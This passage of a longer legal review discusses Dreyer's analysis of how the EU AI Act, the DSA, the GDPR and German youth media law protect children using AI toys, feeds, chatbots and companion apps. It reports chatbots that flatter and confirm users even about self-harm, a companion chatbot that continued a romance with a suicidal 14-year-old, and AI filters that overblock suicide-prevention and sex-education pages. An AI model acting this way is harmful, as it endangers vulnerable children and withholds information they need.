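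A doll that recognises emotions, by contrast, is high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition. Dreyer doubts whether legislators had children's rights in mind when they created this route to high-risk status. The result is also odd, because reading a child's face makes the doll high-risk but collecting her secrets in conversation does not. The GDPR and the ban on exploiting age-related vulnerability still apply to dolls with or without emotion recognition.

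The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys now start on 2 August 2028. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, which replaces the 2009 directive from August 2030, may do more for children who use AI toys, because it requires manufacturers to consider, where appropriate, the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health.

### Labels and computing power

The doll would still have to make clear that it is a machine. Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Dreyer argues that what counts as obvious must depend on the user's age, because a child may not notice what is obvious to an adult. A recital supports this reading for systems meant to interact with children. But according to a legal commentary he cites, if a service is not intended to interact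 directly with minors, it makes no difference that many of them use it. The Act also does not expressly require information to suit the user's age, whereas the DSA does so for terms and conditions.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form, and professional users must disclose deepfakes. Dreyer sees a practical limit, because a provider can label content only when the system produces it. He finds no comprehensive duty to keep the label in place when others share the content. The Act doesn't cover purely private use, so it doesn't require a pupil who makes a deepfake of a classmate for fun to disclose it. These rules have applied since August 2026, although generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marking.

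The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those that pose a systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose one if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Dreyer reports criticism from other authors that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since an efficient, compact model could stay below the threshold and still do considerable harm. The model in a talking doll might be an example. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, including its number of users. But the category is meant for large-scale effects, so even a better measure would probably not cover the model in a doll that harms a few thousand children.

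### How far German law may go further

Dreyer says that the Act leaves Germany little room to regulate AI separately and so fill any gaps, because it is meant to harmonise the law fully across the EU. Some scholars support this reading by citing Article 2(11), which expressly allows member states to protect workers better. They infer that states may not add rules in other areas without similar permission.

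Dreyer finds this plausible for national rules that conflict with the Act, such as a law permitting a banned practice. He also describes a more generous view, under which states may adopt stricter rules where the Act does not regulate a matter exhaustively, for instance if their law isn't aimed specifically at AI, pursues a purpose the Act does not fully cover, or binds only their own authorities.

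Recital 9 supports the second view where children are concerned. It says that the Act should not affect national law on the protection of minors if that law is not specific to AI and pursues other legitimate aims. Dreyer dislikes this recital because it makes children's rights look like a matter for national law rather than the Act. However, it also gives the German states some freedom to act. A ban on selling AI exam software would be risky, but a state could probably tell its own schools not to use it. General rules in the Youth Media Protection State Treaty on contact functions or design that encourages excessive use are also more likely to be upheld than rules written only for chatbots.

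### The case for lighter duties

Companies have a different complaint, that the Act is hard to apply. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. The companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled most with classifying systems, producing documentation and working out who was responsible for what. Hacker, Kilian and Costas recommend more rules for specific sectors and documentation duties in proportion to the risk and the firm, which they describe as clarification and not deregulation.

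Like Dreyer, several of their interviewees questioned fixed risk categories because many harms depend on context, and both sides want clear guidance soon. But the companies object to vague duties because they cause costs and delays, whereas Dreyer fears that such duties let providers overlook children. A precise standard would help with both problems, but the more it resembles a checklist, the less room it leaves for the individual circumstances that matter to Dreyer.

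Fifteen interviews can show what companies find difficult, but not whether children would be as safe under lighter duties. Both studies also had backers with an interest in the subject, as the German AI Association, an industry group, supported one and a children's charity commissioned the other. The Digital Omnibus moved partly towards the companies' position. It simplified documentation for smaller firms and moved machinery to a sector-specific regime, but kept toys under the Act's general system.

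### Five goals for children's organisations

The last part of Dreyer's report is a plan for organisations that want to influence how the Act works in practice. He sets five goals:

- Providers should know that children's rights are a compulsory part of their assessments.
- Technical standards, guidelines and the Commission's further legal acts should deal with children's rights explicitly.
- Everyone who applies the Act should have a common method for assessing risks to these rights, including child rights impact assessments.
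- Supervisory authorities should have specialist units or ombudspersons for children.
- There should be forums for discussing changes to the Act itself, such as an express reference to the Convention and a right for children's organisations to complain.

He considers the first goal urgent, expects the third to take several years and describes the last two as long-term. Children played no part in drafting the Act, not even a symbolic one, so he also wants youth panels and consultations at every level.

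The second goal probably offers the most influence, because one standard can shape the work of hundreds of providers. It is also hard to reach. Dreyer writes that civil society can join the European committees only through three organisations, which represent consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. If standards bodies lack the legitimacy to decide on fundamental rights, adding a few child rights experts to their committees will improve the decisions but will not fully solve that problem.

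The Digital Omnibus affects this plan by extending deadlines, which gives organisations more time to influence the standards, and by moving some supervision to Brussels. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large platforms and search engines. A specialist unit for children in the Bundesnetzagentur would therefore have no direct authority over many of the best-known chatbots, although it could still deal with toys. The AI Office must also write the questionnaire that schools and other public bodies will use for their fundamental rights assessments. Including a few questions about children might achieve more than a long awareness campaign.

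Dreyer criticised the Act because it describes AI literacy as valuable but makes nobody responsible for teaching it to the public. The amended Article 4 requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy and requires the Commission and member states to help them, but it still creates no such duty towards children.

Dreyer points to the Commission's evaluation of the Act, first due in 2028, as an opportunity for reform. By then, the duties for exam software will have applied for less than a year, and those for AI in toys will have only just begun to apply.

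## Recommender systems, chatbots and companion apps, 2020 to 2026

The AI systems that children use most, social media feeds and general chatbots, mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending that class to the recommender systems that select and rank what each user sees on very large social media platforms. The proposal was dropped in the final negotiations, so the DSA is the main EU law on how feeds affect children.

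Dreyer came to platforms through media law. In *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder*, Schulz and Dreyer (2018) commented on the German states' plans for media regulation, including rules for media intermediaries. Dreyer then worked with Matthias Kettemann, Schulz and T. J. Seipp on the chapter *European Media Law in Times of Digitality* (2022), in which they ask whether European media law has kept up with the move to social media. They build on a large study from Germany's EU presidency in 2020 and expect a truly digital European media order to emerge.

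### How the DSA applies to feeds

Four articles of the DSA matter most here:

- Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria by which they recommend content, and any options users have to change them.
- Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.
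- Articles 34 and 35 require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to children's rights, and to reduce them.

Stapf, Dreyer, Laura Schelenz, Sünje Andresen and Jessica Heesen examined Article 28 in 2023, before the DSA fully applied. Although a recital suggests extra conditions, in their view the article covers any platform that children could in theory use without major obstacles. A platform can avoid it only with an age check that is hard to get round. The article does not cover messengers such as WhatsApp or services that publish only their own content. It also exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover below €10 million. They regretted this exemption because it depends on the company's size rather than the danger to children.

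Article 28 does not list the measures a platform must take. Stapf and her co-authors count everything from default settings to help for a child after something has gone wrong as a measure, and they judge the level of protection by all the measures together. They expect regulators to interfere less with a platform that documents its risks well and develops its measures with children. This somewhat resembles the leeway FSM members have, but without an independent body between the platform and the regulator.

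The Commission's 2025 guidelines are more specific. They recommend making minors' accounts private by default and limiting infinite scrolling, autoplay and streaks, which reward a child for using an app every day. Dreyer describes them in *Zwischen KI-Regelwerk und Regelungslücke*, his chapter in Weßel and von Gross (2026), *Aufwachsen mit KI*. The guidelines aren't binding, but he thinks platforms now have enough information about what can put younger users at risk.

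He also tells youth workers that Article 27 gives children a right to an explanation of how recommendations work. That description is generous, because a girl whose feed is full of diet videos can look up the platform's general criteria in its terms and conditions, but Article 27 does not entitle her to learn why she in particular gets these videos. Dreyer's own doubts about information duties also apply here, since few children will read the terms.

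The Commission is mainly responsible for enforcement against the largest platforms. According to Dreyer's chapter, it opened proceedings against TikTok in spring 2026 that focus on personalised recommendations and endless scrolling. The case seems to be older, because a Leibniz Institute for Media Research overview of his interviews from early 2026 already quotes him on a Commission communication that TikTok was breaching the DSA. He took the communication as proof that regulators can enforce the law.

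### Harm that adds up

Andresen and Dreyer (2025) argue in *About Constant Dripping and the Sum of Its Parts* that posts which are harmless individually can together impair a child's development. One video praising a slim waist probably does a 13-year-old no harm, but hundreds of them might. Their examples are beauty ideals, discriminatory opinions and the outdated gender roles promoted by "tradwives".

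German youth protection law has difficulty with this because examiners rate items individually, and most of these posts fall below the threshold for impairing development. Article 28 of the DSA fits better because it covers the design of a whole platform. But a child may see much the same material on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and each company is responsible only for its own service. Dreyer and Schulz made a similar point in 2018 about automated decisions under the GDPR.

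The harm is harder to show than the gap in the law. *Evidenzbasiert regulieren*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, finds that the observed links between social media use and harm are usually small and depend on context, with considerable uncertainty about cause and effect. Even if the average effect is small, a few children whose feeds are unusually one-sided could be seriously affected. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to know what individual children had seen on several platforms.

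### A 13-year-old and his chatbot

Dreyer wrote the 2026 chapter for people who work with children. His book *No Child's Play – Protecting Minors in the Digital Age*, which the Hans-Bredow-Institut presented the same year, is also for administrators, politicians and academics. The chapter opens with a youth worker who notices that a 13-year-old at the youth centre talks to a chatbot every afternoon. The boy talks less about homework than about his loneliness, his fear of school and his anger at his classmates and parents. Dreyer asks whether the law protects him, and answers that it depends and that the law often does too little in cases like this.

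The problem is the user's relationship with the chatbot more than any single answer. *Kinder und Jugendliche im Gespräch mit KI* (2026), from the BzKJ, the federal agency for youth media protection, warns that chatbots always seem understanding and usually confirm what users think. They may do so even when users put themselves down or talk about revenge or self-harm.

Under the AI Act, the provider must make clear to the boy that he is talking to a machine. He probably knows this already, and being told doesn't relieve his loneliness. Providers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose, and Dreyer thinks this includes any special risks they identify for minors. But a general chatbot is not high-risk, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by the relationships people form with them. The ban on exploiting a child's age would help only if the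 harm met its high threshold.

Article 28 of the DSA protects the boy only if the chatbot is an online platform, meaning a service that makes other people's content available to the public. Lawyers dispute whether a chatbot qualifies, because it normally produces its own output. According to Dreyer, the Commission believed in mid-2026 that it could bring ChatGPT under the DSA only because ChatGPT also searches the web and so works like a search engine. Article 28 would still not protect the boy, because it doesn't cover search engines. Articles 34 and 35 would apply if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The case for applying Article 28 is stronger if he uses a chatbot built into a social network.

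Dreyer says that under the GDPR the provider usually needs consent to process the boy's personal data, and in Germany his parents must give it because he is under 16. If the provider doesn't know his age, it must take appropriate steps to establish it, though companies have so far interpreted this duty very cautiously. Once his parents have agreed, the GDPR still protects his data but doesn't address his dependence on the chatbot. Article 22 doesn't help either, because the chatbot makes no decision about him.

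The JMStV treaty covers the chatbot's answers if they count as the provider's own content, which is unsettled. If they do, the provider must keep harmful answers away from children of the boy's age. Since December 2025, age ratings can also take account of risks to a child's "personal integrity", such as excessive use or emotional dependence. Of anything in the four laws, this comes closest to the boy's problem, but no supervisory authority has yet decided whether a simulated relationship counts as such a risk.

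So nobody has to adapt the chatbot's answers to a 13-year-old, and there is no fixed duty to check his age. Large providers have begun to estimate users' ages to exclude those who are too young. Dreyer expects some of these children to move to other chatbots, which may be less regulated.

Companion apps are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Dreyer considers them the most urgent case. He cites a 14-year-old in Florida who became intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI and took his own life in February 2024. The chatbot had apparently continued the fantasy relationship even though he had spoken of suicide. The company settled with his family in January 2026, so no court decided whether it was to blame. The four laws have the same gaps for companion apps as for general chatbots, even though companion apps are built to produce emotional attachment.

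### Where the law works better, and where protection does harm

The rules are clearer for image generators. AI-generated depictions of child sexual abuse are a crime in Germany whether or not they show a real child. Sexual deepfakes of classmates are harder to prosecute. According to Dreyer, existing offences, such as insult and defamation, don't address what is wrong with them, and legislators are discussing a new offence.

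AI in schools has the strictest rules of the six applications in the chapter, but it is unclear whether those rules cover learning apps that children use voluntarily at home. It is also unclear who is liable for a wrong assessment, since the Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

Filters and age checks are meant to protect children but can also restrict their rights. Dreyer's main concern is overblocking. AI filters regularly block sex education, information for LGBTQ+ teenagers and suicide prevention services. This most harms the children who need such pages, and they may not want to ask a parent to unlock them. Estimating age from faces or behaviour raises a privacy problem, because it requires sensitive data that companies must keep to a minimum under the GDPR.

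### The Düsseldorf decision

German law cannot simply fill the gaps in EU law. Since 2020, the state media authorities have been trying to block pornography sites that lack reliable age checks. In November 2025, the administrative court in Düsseldorf lifted their blocking orders in cases about Pornhub and YouPorn, whose operators were based in Cyprus.

According to Dreyer, the court gave two reasons for its decision. The first is that the DSA fully harmonises the law in this area and takes precedence over national rules. The second is the country-of-origin principle, under which an online company based in the EU is mainly subject to the law of its home state, so Germany cannot readily enforce its youth protection rules against companies in Cyprus. Judging by the case number, these were interim proceedings, so the decision may not be final.

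If the court is right, only the EU can make effective rules for these companies. Dreyer cites the legal journalist Max Kolter, who thinks the treaty's new instruments, including protection built into operating systems and payment blocking, would then matter little in practice.

A 2026 opinion from die medienanstalten, the media authorities' joint organisation, supports a different view. It concludes that German legislators may pass general youth protection rules if these become binding on a provider only through an order against that particular provider. This is a better answer to the argument about Cyprus than to the one about the DSA, because an individual order is no use if EU law has already settled the matter.

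### Three reforms

Dreyer proposes three reforms but doesn't expect any of them soon. One is for the states to explicitly include AI systems in the JMStV, above all chatbots and companion apps that children can use. Jörg Ukrow had called for this in a 2024 legal opinion. The change would clarify providers' responsibility and allow them to join Germany's system of regulated self-regulation.

The Düsseldorf decision partly weakens this proposal. A chatbot company with its European headquarters in Dublin could rely on the country-of-origin principle, as the Cypriot companies did, but a company with no establishment in the EU could not. If a pure chatbot isn't an intermediary, the DSA doesn't apply to it. That leaves the 13-year-old unprotected, but it also means the DSA can't displace German law, so the German states have some room to act.

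The AI Act leaves the states more freedom to make general rules than rules written for AI, so they could instead regulate every service that simulates a personal relationship with a child, whatever technology it uses. That would be legally safer, though less explicit than Dreyer wants. It would not give companies outside the KJM's reach a reason to join the FSM.

The states could make such a change through their planned Digital Media State Treaty. Meese (2025) explains in *Federal states propose new digital media treaty* that the treaty's first part mainly implements EU laws on media freedom, political advertising and AI. The second part is to reform the JMStV, and Schulz, Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Kettemann and Tobias Mast have written a joint opinion on the proposal. The treaty had not been concluded as of August 2026, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung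 medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026).

Dreyer's second proposed reform would require a child rights impact assessment, a structured examination of how a product affects children's rights, before the launch of any AI system that children can use. He compares it to checking toys for small parts and medicines for side effects in children, and calls the lack of such a check for chatbots the structural flaw of the AI Act.

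The comparison with medicines makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. A regulator must approve a medicine, whereas Dreyer doesn't say that anyone other than the provider would review the assessment. A company could write a careful report, conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable and launch the product. The duty would be more effective if the provider had to publish the report or submit it to an authority. The EU would also have to impose it, because a German condition for selling AI systems would very probably conflict with the AI Act.

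The third reform, stronger enforcement, fits best with the Düsseldorf decision because most of it would happen at EU level. Dreyer wants the guidelines on Article 28 to become more binding. He also hopes that the Digital Fairness Act, an EU law in preparation when he wrote, will restrict manipulative design in all digital services. Such a law could cover companion apps whether or not they count as platforms.

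Within Germany, he criticises the number of authorities and the lack of reliable coordination between them. Besides the media authorities and the KJM, there are 17 data protection commissioners, a unit in the BzKJ for children's rights on smaller platforms, and the Commission with its AI Office. In Dreyer's example, a youth worker might not know whom to call. Merging these bodies would be difficult because the constitution limits joint administration by the federal government and the states. *Zum DDG-Referentenentwurf des BMDV* (Mast, Kettemann and colleagues, 2023), an opinion that Schulz and Dreyer co-wrote, has a section on this limit.

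Dreyer thinks that until the law improves, media educators are the only tangible protection for children who use companion apps. He adds that their work must not become an excuse for poor regulation.

### Age limits for social media

Dreyer opposes a general ban on social media for children, a simpler rule that many politicians favour. Australia has barred children under 16 from creating social media profiles since December 2025, and several European countries are planning age limits.

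He objects partly on legal grounds, arguing that a German ban would fail because of the DSA and the country-of-origin principle, and would also be disproportionate. The technology policy think tank interface likewise warns in its *Position Statement* that a national age limit could fail because the DSA takes precedence. Dreyer therefore interprets national plans mainly as pressure on the EU. In March 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked two advisers to co-chair a panel on child safety and possible age restrictions, according to the panel's report, *Child Safety Online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026).

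An EU-wide limit would avoid the conflict with national law, so his practical objections matter more. He says children would find ways around the ban and might not ask an adult for help because they had broken the rules. Platforms could switch off their protections for minors by arguing that they had no underage users. He also thinks no age check can be fully effective, private and easy to use at once.

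The argument about platforms switching off protections is weaker than the others. If the limit were 16, users aged 16 and 17 would still be minors, and Article 28 would still apply. Platforms might well drop features for younger children, but the EU could require them to keep those features as long as many children got past the age check.

The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger argues for a ban in the University of Lucerne's *NZZ Debate* (2025). He considers social media addictive and wants companies to obtain approval before entering the market, as drug manufacturers do, by showing that their products don't harm young people. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, which is attractive when the evidence is uncertain and outsiders can't see the data. In his doctoral thesis, Dreyer offers some support for acting early, since he accepts that legislators may restrict media based on a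 forecast.

Dreyer says it is extremely hard to prove that media use causes mental illness, although evidence is growing that certain kinds of use are linked to certain illnesses. The difficulty of proving harm counts against excluding every child, because children would also lose access to friends and information. It counts less against limiting autoplay, because children would lose little. He can therefore consistently support action on cumulative harm and oppose a ban, provided that regulators enforce the design rules. If they don't, the case for an age limit becomes stronger.

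An age limit for social media would not necessarily cover chatbots. The 13-year-old at the youth centre could still talk to his chatbot every afternoon, and other children might turn to chatbots if they lost access to social media.
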